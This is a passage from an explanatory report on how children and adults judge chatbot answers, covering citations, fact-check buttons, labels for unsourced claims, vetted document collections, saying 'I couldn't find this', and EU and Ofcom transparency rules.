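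Surveys of children's trust in chatbots are harder to interpret because "trust" can mean different things. A child who says she trusts a chatbot may mean that its answers are true, that it does its job or that it is nice. If citations raised her rating, a researcher would still have to ask her which she meant.

### What students made of the source and fact-check tools

The software let students upload documents for their chatbot to draw on. One high school student thought a chatbot would be more trustworthy if it used physics textbooks directly. Others saw citations as a way to check an answer. So at least some teenagers understand what a source is for. But the interviews covered what students thought of these tools, and Ozturk and colleagues don't report how often students uploaded a document or traced an answer back to one.

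The student's reasoning about textbooks was sound, but the tests of citation faithfulness showed that a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

A button called Fact Check sent the chatbot's reply to a second model, which reviewed each claim and suggested corrections. Another button put the same question to two models and showed the answers side by side. Both are easy to use, and disagreement between the models suggests that something needs checking. Agreement is less informative, because two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The student is also relying on generated text and hasn't seen a source.

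The software may have accidentally taught some students the wrong lesson. After a chatbot made many mistakes, one student in the middle group added a rule telling it to double-check information before answering. The student said this "helped a lot" and saw the words "double check the information" in the chatbot's displayed reasoning.

But the researchers had built the software to insert mistakes. Another model graded each chatbot's settings, and if it rated them vague or incoherent, the software rewrote the reply to make it wrong. It stopped once the settings improved, and students weren't told. The new rule may therefore have helped because it made the settings more specific, which switched off the planted errors. The displayed reasoning was also generated text, and it doesn't show that the chatbot checked anything.

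### Learning where an agent gets its information

Children might judge AI answers better if they knew more about where the answers come from. Ozturk and colleagues write that children's trust "shifted most" when they learned about an agent's information sources, but the evidence in the paper they cite, *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues, 2022), is much weaker than this claim suggests.

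The study held two online workshops of about three hours each, where children and parents from eight countries programmed Amazon's Alexa to answer questions about carbon footprints. Of the 49 participants, 27 were children aged 11 to 17. A companion paper, *Learning Affects Trust* (2022), by Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, reports that in only 24% of written answers did participants say the programming activity had changed their trust. Forty people completed that survey, so this is probably about ten people.

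Among the roughly ten children and parents who felt their trust had changed, the most common reason was learning where the agent got its information, such as from the internet or from people. The researchers combined the children's reasons with the parents' and counted how often each was given, which doesn't show how much anyone's trust changed. The finding is a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show that telling children about sources works.

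Learning more sometimes made people less cautious. After programming an agent, participants who had never studied AI thought agents were correct more often. Children's trust in agents' answers also rose after a session on technology's effects on society. By contrast, Van Brummelen and colleagues cite two studies in which children trusted robots less, one after lessons on the robots' social impact and the other after lessons on how people program them.

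These results don't necessarily conflict, because the lessons and machines differed. A child who had thought Alexa made everything up might reasonably trust it more after learning that it looks things up. The workshops with Alexa didn't measure whether participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

Ozturk and colleagues also cite Li, Song and colleagues (2026), who tested chatbots for learning science and mathematics in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. They found that learners adopted wrong answers less often when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. The paper's summary doesn't say that the learners were children, so the finding isn't direct evidence about children.

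The chatbot that made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers always expressed uncertainty. Like the random doubts in the medical experiment with adults, this didn't show learners which answers to distrust. The effects on learning were mixed, and Li and colleagues conclude that the signal needs to be more credible. They also say that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

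Shorter answers helped learners notice logical errors but didn't lead them to use other resources more.

### Lessons with mistakes in them

In experiments by Orticio and colleagues, children checked more after seeing obvious falsehoods, so a teacher might want a class to see AI make mistakes. This is difficult with good models, because a class could use one for a whole lesson without seeing a mistake.

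*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, software that lets young children give a toy a personality and talk to it. Teachers can make the toy state false facts, so they don't have to wait for a real error. In one lesson, children checked what the AI had told them against a text they were reading in class.

This is a good first exercise because the child already has the right page. Checking an ordinary AI answer takes more skill. Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it or its claims, so the child has to choose what to search for and decide which results to believe.

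Pictures can make mistakes easier to see. Dangol and colleagues had 21 children aged 6 to 11 solve puzzles made of colored grids, then ask OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve the same ones and explain its reasoning. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw when the model's grid was wrong, and they were surprised that it failed puzzles they found easy. Current models solve much harder puzzles of this kind, so a teacher repeating the exercise might have to plant errors too.

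Unlike a grid with a wrong-colored square, a false sentence has no visual sign of its error. Dangol and colleagues recount a newspaper story about eighth-graders researching prophets through internet searches that included AI answers. One answer said that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts, and students wrote it down without questioning it. Children who have learned to spot errors in grids could also become overconfident about spotting them in text.

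Teachers can also teach with AI answers that lack sources. An opinion piece in Education Week (2025) argues that teachers shouldn't wait for AI companies to fix their models, and gives an AI response without sources as an example of something a few hours of instruction could help with. That seems plausible, but a fair test would have to check students' judgement, preferably both on the day of the lesson and months later.

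Students in the two older groups made large gains on a questionnaire after the chatbot-building workshops, reporting that they understood AI better and knew more about its mistakes. The study had no comparison group, and because the second survey came at the end of the workshop, the gains may not have lasted. One of the statements was "I regularly fact-check AI-generated responses before trusting them", but a two-day camp gives students little time to form a regular habit. The French students who said they knew most about AI were, if anything, worse at judging its answers, so students' own reports are a poor measure of whether a lesson has worked.

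## Design options for people who will not open a source

A link helps only people who open it or recognize where it leads. For everyone else, an assistant has to show or say where a claim came from in the answer itself, or bring in someone who will check it. Nearly all the evidence on how to do this comes from studies of adults, so applying it to children involves some guesswork.

### Naming the source in the sentence

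An assistant can describe the source within the sentence ("scientists who watched octopuses sleep found") instead of adding a small number after the claim. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the phrase also works in speech. Naming the source can help some adults, such as those in the Technion study who judged the chatbot by the kinds of sources it cited.

A model can mention an authority without giving the user anything to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 chatbot exchanges from 2023 to 2025. Where a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the chatbots' answers referred to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In their invented example, a chatbot says that applications close on Friday "according to the agency's official notice" but doesn't show the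 notice.

The real gap is probably smaller, because the saved conversations may be missing links that users saw. The researchers also found the attributions by matching phrases, which can pick up harmless uses. Even so, phrases like "experts say" seem far too common in generated text to indicate that a source exists.

To reduce this risk, the software could supply the name itself, but only for pages it has fetched and checked against the sentence. For children, it should also describe the source. "Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology" means little to most nine-year-olds, while "scientists who watched octopuses sleep" tells them why these people might know. Naming the source works best for listeners and slow readers. It is less useful to adults who can't tell a reliable name from an unreliable one.

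### Showing the source's words

The assistant could also display the relevant sentence from the cited page directly below its claim. Irons and colleagues found that adults judged answers faster and about as well when they read three matching paragraphs instead of a full article.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that unfold in small steps, from a claim to an excerpt and then to the evidence the excerpt cites. In a lab study, participants revised AI-generated claims substantially better with these citations than with a tool for chatting with research papers, and with similar effort. The result is encouraging for people who already work with sources, but it provides little evidence about children.

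A quotation shows what a source says, but not how the assistant derived its claim from it. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) propose labels for that step. Suppose a source says that a cat sat on a mat. An assistant could quote the sentence, say that an animal sat on the mat (which assumes that cats are animals), or deduce that the cat can sit. An ordinary checker would mark all three as supported, and the researchers worry that readers who see "supported" may not ask how the source supports the claim.

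In the octopus answer, such labels would separate the paraphrase about skin from the inference about dreaming. Sarkar and colleagues haven't tested their labels with readers, and they acknowledge that too many categories would be useless. For a child, two labels may be enough, such as "the page says this" and "this app worked this out".

Displayed quotations won't help readers who can't understand them, since a phrase like "homeostatically regulated" is just as difficult in a box. Quotations can also lose their context, as the copied octopus sentence did. They work best for confident readers, or when the source is written at the reader's level.

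### Marking claims that have no source

To spot a claim the model wrote itself, users currently have to notice that it has no link. An assistant could instead label such claims, with wording such as "this app did not look this up". The main objection comes from research on misinformation warnings, which found that warning people about some items can make the others seem truer, an effect psychologists call the implied truth effect.

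Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 24 news headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warning lowered the average accuracy rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These increases are tiny, though about a third as large as the effect of the warning.

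A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines were stamped, this fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped false ones.

The researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines and that a headline without a stamp was either true or unchecked, so the effect wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Each person in this group saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, with stamps on 12 of the false ones. Of the 20 without stamps, 16 (80%) were true, compared with 50% of all the headlines. People were right to trust the unstamped headlines more on average, but they also trusted the four false ones more.

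Results for AI labels are mixed. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labeling some AI-made images led people to believe misleading claims more often when they appeared with human-made images. People also believed true claims less often when the accompanying image was labeled. The paper mentions earlier research that found no such spillover from labels on headlines. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which reviews studies of AI labels, cites several that report these side effects and several that found the labels useful.

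Whether the implied truth effect carries over to AI answers probably depends on which claims the assistant marks. If it marks only the claims it didn't look up, the marks would work like warnings, so a mark on the sentence about hearts could make the weaker, unmarked claim about dreaming look checked.

If the assistant marks only the sourced claims, the same reasoning predicts that unmarked claims will instead seem less true. Pennycook and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they stamped most true headlines "TRUE" and most false ones "FALSE", the odds that people would share an unstamped headline fell by about a fifth compared with using no stamps. They didn't test "TRUE" stamps alone. In the octopus answer, marking only sourced claims could make readers doubt that octopuses have three hearts, the best-established fact in the answer.

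None of these experiments tested sentences within a single answer, so this is a prediction. It also assumes that people notice what is unmarked, and AI users often don't seem to notice missing links. Some readers will also take "from a web page" to mean "true", though web pages can be wrong.

The safest design is probably to label every factual claim, including those the model worked out itself. This would clutter a long answer, so it suits short ones. It also suits children old enough to read the labels.

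### Answering from a vetted collection

A system that answers only from approved documents leaves judging the sources to whoever chose them. Two trials published in 2026 show the benefits and drawbacks of this approach, though neither tested a system made for children.

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, an assistant for people who work in international development that draws its answers from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. AVA breaks a question into parts, finds relevant passages and drafts an answer that ties each claim to a passage. A second model then checks how much of the draft the passages support and whether the sources agree. If the evidence is too weak, AVA tells the user it can't answer, explains why and suggests other questions. Each citation links to the exact page, and hovering over it shows the quoted words.

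Expanding AVA's collection from about 50 reports to its full size in July 2025 cut the share of questions it declined from between 40% and 70% to less than 10%.

Of 20 users the researchers interviewed, 17 gave the citations the highest score for usefulness. They mostly checked claims that were surprising or contained numbers, and none reported a citation that didn't match its source. But they checked only some of the claims, so their reports don't establish how accurate the citations were overall. The World Bank's name may have discouraged checking. One policy analyst said that, with such a source, there was no need to worry about having done too little research.

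AVA may not save its users much time. People randomly given access reported no significant time savings compared with people on the waiting list, although only 364 of the 2,764 registrants were in the final analysis. The paper's summary links regular use to savings of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, but the estimates in its results are 1.8 to 3.3 hours, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. The summary's higher figures seem to include a difference between regular and one-time users that existed before the trial.

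In the second trial, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a public service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*). They generated 287 questions before a referendum on whether to resume membership talks. The system answered each question twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers.

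| What reviewers found | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| The answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| At least one source was unsuitable | 6% | 35% |
| The answer was accurate, if it addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| The answer was publishable with minor edits, if it addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The second row isn't a fair comparison because the rejection criteria differed. Reviewers could reject a vetted article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The articles also dated from 2011 to 2013, which explains many of the unanswered questions. The system usually reported when the collection lacked an adequate answer.

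Web answers with an unsuitable source addressed the question about as often as other web answers, and their writing wasn't significantly worse. Readers who won't open the sources therefore can't rely on the quality of the writing to spot an unsuitable one.

The researchers also tested whether giving the model a list of preferred sites would steer its web searches. With the list, 21% of citations went to those sites, compared with 12% without it. The other sites weren't necessarily bad, but the result shows how little an instruction can achieve. AVA's software is much more restrictive because it searches only its own library. Parents choosing an assistant advertised as using trusted sources would benefit from knowing whether it can search only those sources or has just been asked to prefer them.

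Vetted collections seem well suited to schoolwork, because the topics are predictable and a publisher could provide pages that children can read. They are a poor fit for a curious child who might ask about anything. Someone also has to keep the collection current and decide what belongs in it, and Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list gives its editors a lot of power. Even with a good collection, the model can still answer from training and attach a suitable page as its source.

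### Saying "I couldn't find this"

Any assistant that searches can tell the user when it finds nothing, whether or not it searches a vetted collection. The user doesn't need to click anything or know anything about sources.

Most of the AVA users interviewed preferred "I don't know" to a guess, and one called it "half of the answer". Another said that if AVA kept saying it, "I'm just going to go and use Google". A third user found the phrase rude. Karnatak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found bare refusals more frustrating than refusals that gave a reason or suggested an alternative.

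One user suggested "I am still learning about this" as a gentler wording. That would be a bad choice for children because it implies that the assistant will know the answer tomorrow. "I couldn't find a page about this, but it might still be true" is more accurate.

In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to checkable claims. That figure excludes people who read the answer and left, so it isn't comparable to a click rate. When people were looking for information, a refusal was more closely associated with disputing the answer than with asking for evidence.

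Admitting uncertainty can also earn some goodwill. One woman interviewed by Warren and colleagues took a low-confidence label to mean the company wanted users to "at least know we're trying". Children may be less forgiving, as Lovato found when voice assistants couldn't answer their questions about unicorns.

If an assistant declines too often, users will switch to one that always answers. Declining is therefore most useful when a wrong answer could do real harm, such as one about the dose of a medicine.

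### Bringing in a parent or teacher

For children who can't check a source themselves, the assistant could ask an adult to do it, perhaps by sending the page to a parent's phone or showing a teacher which claims in a pupil's answer had no source. The evidence for this is indirect. In the interviews by Goldstein and colleagues, the children who chose to learn from a person trusted the answer more, but most chose a platform.

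Many adults would probably not use such a feature. According to Ofcom's *How to promote Media Literacy* (2026), 93% of UK parents know about tools for supporting children online, but only 76% of those with children aged 3 to 17 use at least one. Parents also tend to act late. The share who set up filters or controls rises from 23% to 34% after a child has encountered harmful content. A false sentence about octopuses is unlikely to alarm anyone, so it probably wouldn't prompt people to start using the feature.

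Some parents are no better than their children at judging sources, and older children may not want a parent to see their questions. This option seems best for young children using a shared device at home, and for classrooms, where a teacher can go through the source with everyone.

### The octopus answer rewritten

The two versions below are untested illustrations that combine several of these options. The first is for a nine-year-old reader.

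> Do octopuses have three hearts? Yes. This app did not look that up, but you can check it in a book about octopuses. Do octopuses dream? Maybe. Scientists in Japan watched octopuses sleep. About once an hour, their skin went through the patterns it makes when they are awake. The scientists' institute wrote, "they could be doing something similar to dreaming." The octopuses might instead be practising how to hide. The scientists don't know which idea is right.

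The child's two questions are separate so that each answer can have its own origin. The answer about hearts no longer explains what each heart does, because every extra fact would need a label. A better assistant would look up the hearts too, but leaving that answer unsourced shows how the label works.

The revised answer puts the copied sentence in quotation marks, names its source, and restores the other explanation beside it. It leaves out the inference from human dreaming. It also says that "the scientists" don't know, because the institute's page supports that, while "nobody knows" would be another synthesized claim.

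The wording uses "this app" instead of "I" because a chatbot that talks like a person may encourage a child to treat it as one, as Sophia did with the chatbot that claimed to like Nike. But first-person doubt worked better with adults than general wording did, so "I" might be clearer.

The second version is for an assistant to speak aloud.

> Yes, octopuses have three hearts. I didn't look that part up. I did look up dreaming, and scientists aren't sure if octopuses do it. Scientists in Japan watched octopuses sleeping. Now and then, the octopuses' skin changed patterns, like it does when they're awake. The scientists say the octopuses might be doing something like dreaming, or practising how to hide. Shall I send the scientists' page to a grown-up?

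The unsourced claim about hearts comes first and the scientists come last, so a listener is less likely to think that the scientists also vouched for that claim. There is no quotation, because a child can't hear quotation marks. "Scientists in Japan" is three words shorter than the institute's full name. The assistant says "I" because "this app" might sound as if it meant something else. The closing question gives a child who can't search alone a way to get the claim checked.

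The spoken version is slightly shorter than the original answer, mainly because it makes fewer claims. A weakness of both versions is that they might make a child doubt the claim about hearts more than the one about dreams.

### What official rules ask for

None of the main rules or guidelines requires an assistant to show where each claim came from.

The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act have been in force since 2 August 2026. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, explains that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Synthetic text, images, video and audio must also carry a mark that software can read. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, describes separate duties to label certain deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

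Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. According to another firm, COBALT, generative systems already on the market in August had to start marking what they produce by 2 December 2026, a deadline that has now passed.

These duties apply to the whole system or the whole output. A child who is told that an AI wrote the octopus answer still can't tell which claim came from a source, the one about skin or the one about dreaming. A mark that only software can read gives the child no information.

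In June 2026, Ofcom recommended that chatbots give users meaningful context about content and its sources, and said that "visible citations to reliable sources" would help. But it didn't ask for a citation on each claim or say what to do when there is no source, so a row of links under the answer would probably satisfy the recommendations. Companies are also free to ignore them, and Ofcom will review them in 2029.

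UNICEF's guidance on AI and children calls for transparency and for explanations that children can understand. These are general principles for AI systems rather than rules about individual sentences.

### Whether design or teaching should carry the burden

Design matters because most people won't take extra steps. Ofcom found that few people change default content settings, even when prompted, and Pew's records show that people rarely open the links in AI summaries. Anything an assistant shows by default also reaches people who have never been taught to check sources. Ofcom says that responsibility for keeping children safe online "must fall on the platforms themselves", though that statement isn't specifically about citations.

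The best experimental evidence for design comes from Kim and colleagues. The adults in their study, who received no training, accepted fewer wrong answers when they had good sources.

The case for teaching lateral reading is that a child who sees the label "the page says" still has to judge the page. The Icelandic reviewers objected to sources in more than a third of the web answers they read. Interfaces also differ between assistants and change without warning, but a child who has learned lateral reading can use it with any assistant, including those whose makers ignore Ofcom.

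The most encouraging evidence for teaching people to check comes from Orticio and colleagues. Their experiments quickly got young children to check more, though the change may not last or extend to web pages. Ofcom says media literacy takes time, support and investment, and that organisations with trusted relationships in their communities teach it best. It also says funding for community programs is often short-term and hard to find.

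There is a stronger case for starting with design than with teaching. Even experts can't reliably tell which sentences came from a source just by reading them, so no lesson could teach a nine-year-old to do it. Only the company that makes the assistant can add that information. Once the app shows it, a teacher can explain what "this app did not look that up" means and spend the rest of the lesson on how to judge the sources the app did use.
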